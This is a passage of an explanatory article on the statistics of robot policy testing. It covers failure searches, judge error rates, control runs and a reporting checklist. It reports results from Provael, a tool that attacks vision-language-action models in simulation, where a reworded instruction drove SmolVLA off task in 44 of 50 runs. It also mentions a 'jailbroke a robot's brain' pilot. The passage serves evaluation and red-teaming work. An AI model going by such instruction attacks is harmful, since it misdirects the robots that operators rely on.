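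Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval was very wide, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, a method from the same family as SureSim, used labelled answers from each model and got the direction right, but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points. On maths questions, the two models were almost tied and the judge's error rates did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The shared correction can therefore get a close comparison wrong even when the error rates pass a check for equality.

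The choice of scenes can also bias a comparison between policies. If a tester searches for scenes where the old policy fails and then runs a new policy in them, the new policy will tend to look better even if it is no better overall. The tester can avoid this by running an equally long search against each policy, or by comparing them on scenes that neither search chose.

### Failures found by search are not a failure rate

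About 17.5% of the 1,000 scenarios in the cube search contained real failures. The search chose difficult scenarios, so this percentage doesn't predict how often the robot will fail at work. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues' search typically made the humanoid fall within a few dozen episodes, although the humanoid otherwise fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

A deployment failure rate must count each kind of scene in proportion to how often the robot will meet it. Suppose a warehouse is dim for 2% of the robot's working time, and the policy fails in 20% of random dim scenes and 1% of random bright ones. The overall rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%. The 20% has to be measured on random dim scenes, not on those the search kept.

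Some methods for estimating rare failures, such as Neural Bridge Sampling, can recover the failure rate from a targeted search. They track how much more often they sample each kind of scene than it would normally occur, and weight the results accordingly. A genetic algorithm doesn't provide the sampling probabilities needed for this weighting.

### What a control run can show

A control shows how often the oracle reports a failure when the policy is not under attack. Provael, an open-source tool that attacks robot policies in simulation, reports a control result next to each attack's success rate. In its main result, one reworded instruction drove SmolVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, off its task in 44 of 50 runs across ten LIBERO tasks. A harmless rewording did so in 1 of 50 runs, and nonsense text did so in none.

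Sources differ on how many of the 50 runs with no attack went off task. The developer's earlier funding proposal gives three, while Wan and colleagues give two. A later proposal for Provael reports the 44 successes "against 0 benign twins", which probably means that there were no matched pairs in which only the unattacked run went off task. The p-value in that proposal is close to what 42 pairs would produce if only the attacked run went off task in each. Both runs would then have gone off task in the other two of the 44 pairs, so 2 of 50 is the more likely current figure. The small sample matters more than this difference, because the exact 95% interval is about 0.5% to 14% for two runs and 1% to 17% for three.

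An earlier pilot, *I jailbroke a robot's brain with one sentence*, had an even smaller control. The developer reported no off-task behaviour in the unattacked runs of a ten-run test and concluded that the attack had caused every success. But if the true rate of off-task behaviour without an attack were 4%, ten runs would show none 66% of the time.

Wan and colleagues describe the control figure as the false-positive rate of Provael's success rule, but it can also include real failures. The rule counts a run when the policy leaves a preset range of normal behaviour, and the developer labels this range uncalibrated. A control run may have been counted because a limit was too strict, or because the policy really went astray without any attack. Someone has to examine the two or three runs to find out.

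Provael's report also usefully includes attacks that never worked and states that the tool has produced no results on physical robots. Its 95% interval for the attack's success rate, 72% to 100%, allows for similarities between runs of the same task. Treating the 50 runs as independent would have given an interval of 76% to 95%.

The equivalent control for a failure search runs the same policy and judge in random scenarios. The tester can't correct the search's count by subtracting the control rate, because the search makes false alarms more common.

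### A reporting checklist

The following list adapts both Fiedler's advice on language-model judges and the metrics that Wan and colleagues propose for robot judges. The entries on the right continue the cube example, with some invented details.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The search method, its budget and the conditions it could change | Genetic algorithm, 1,000 scenarios, varying the lamp, the obstacle, and the cube's mass and friction |
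| The judge's model, prompt and cameras, and any changes during the search | One vision-language model with a fixed front camera, unchanged throughout |
| The raw number of flags in each condition | 250 dark or obstructed, 150 ordinary |
| How reviewers chose runs and what they found, including "cannot tell" | 50 random flags per group, with 5 and 40 real failures and none undecided |
| The evidence available to reviewers and how often they agreed | Simulator state and three camera views, with two reviewers agreeing on 97 of 100 runs |
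| The corrected count, the method and what the interval covers | 145 real failures among 400 flags, stratified estimate, 122 to 168 from review sampling only |
| An estimate of missed failures | About 30, from 5 in a random sample of 100 unflagged runs |
| The judge's error rates before and during the search | False alarms rose from 5% to 31% of successes, detection stayed near 80% |
| A control in random scenarios, with counts | The judge flagged 14 of 200 runs, and reviewers confirmed 5 |
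| The number of distinct faults | Six, after grouping the confirmed failures by cause |
| For a comparison, separate error rates and review samples for each policy or search | Not applicable, since the tester ran one search on one policy |
| What the result does not measure | Simulation only, and not a deployment failure rate |
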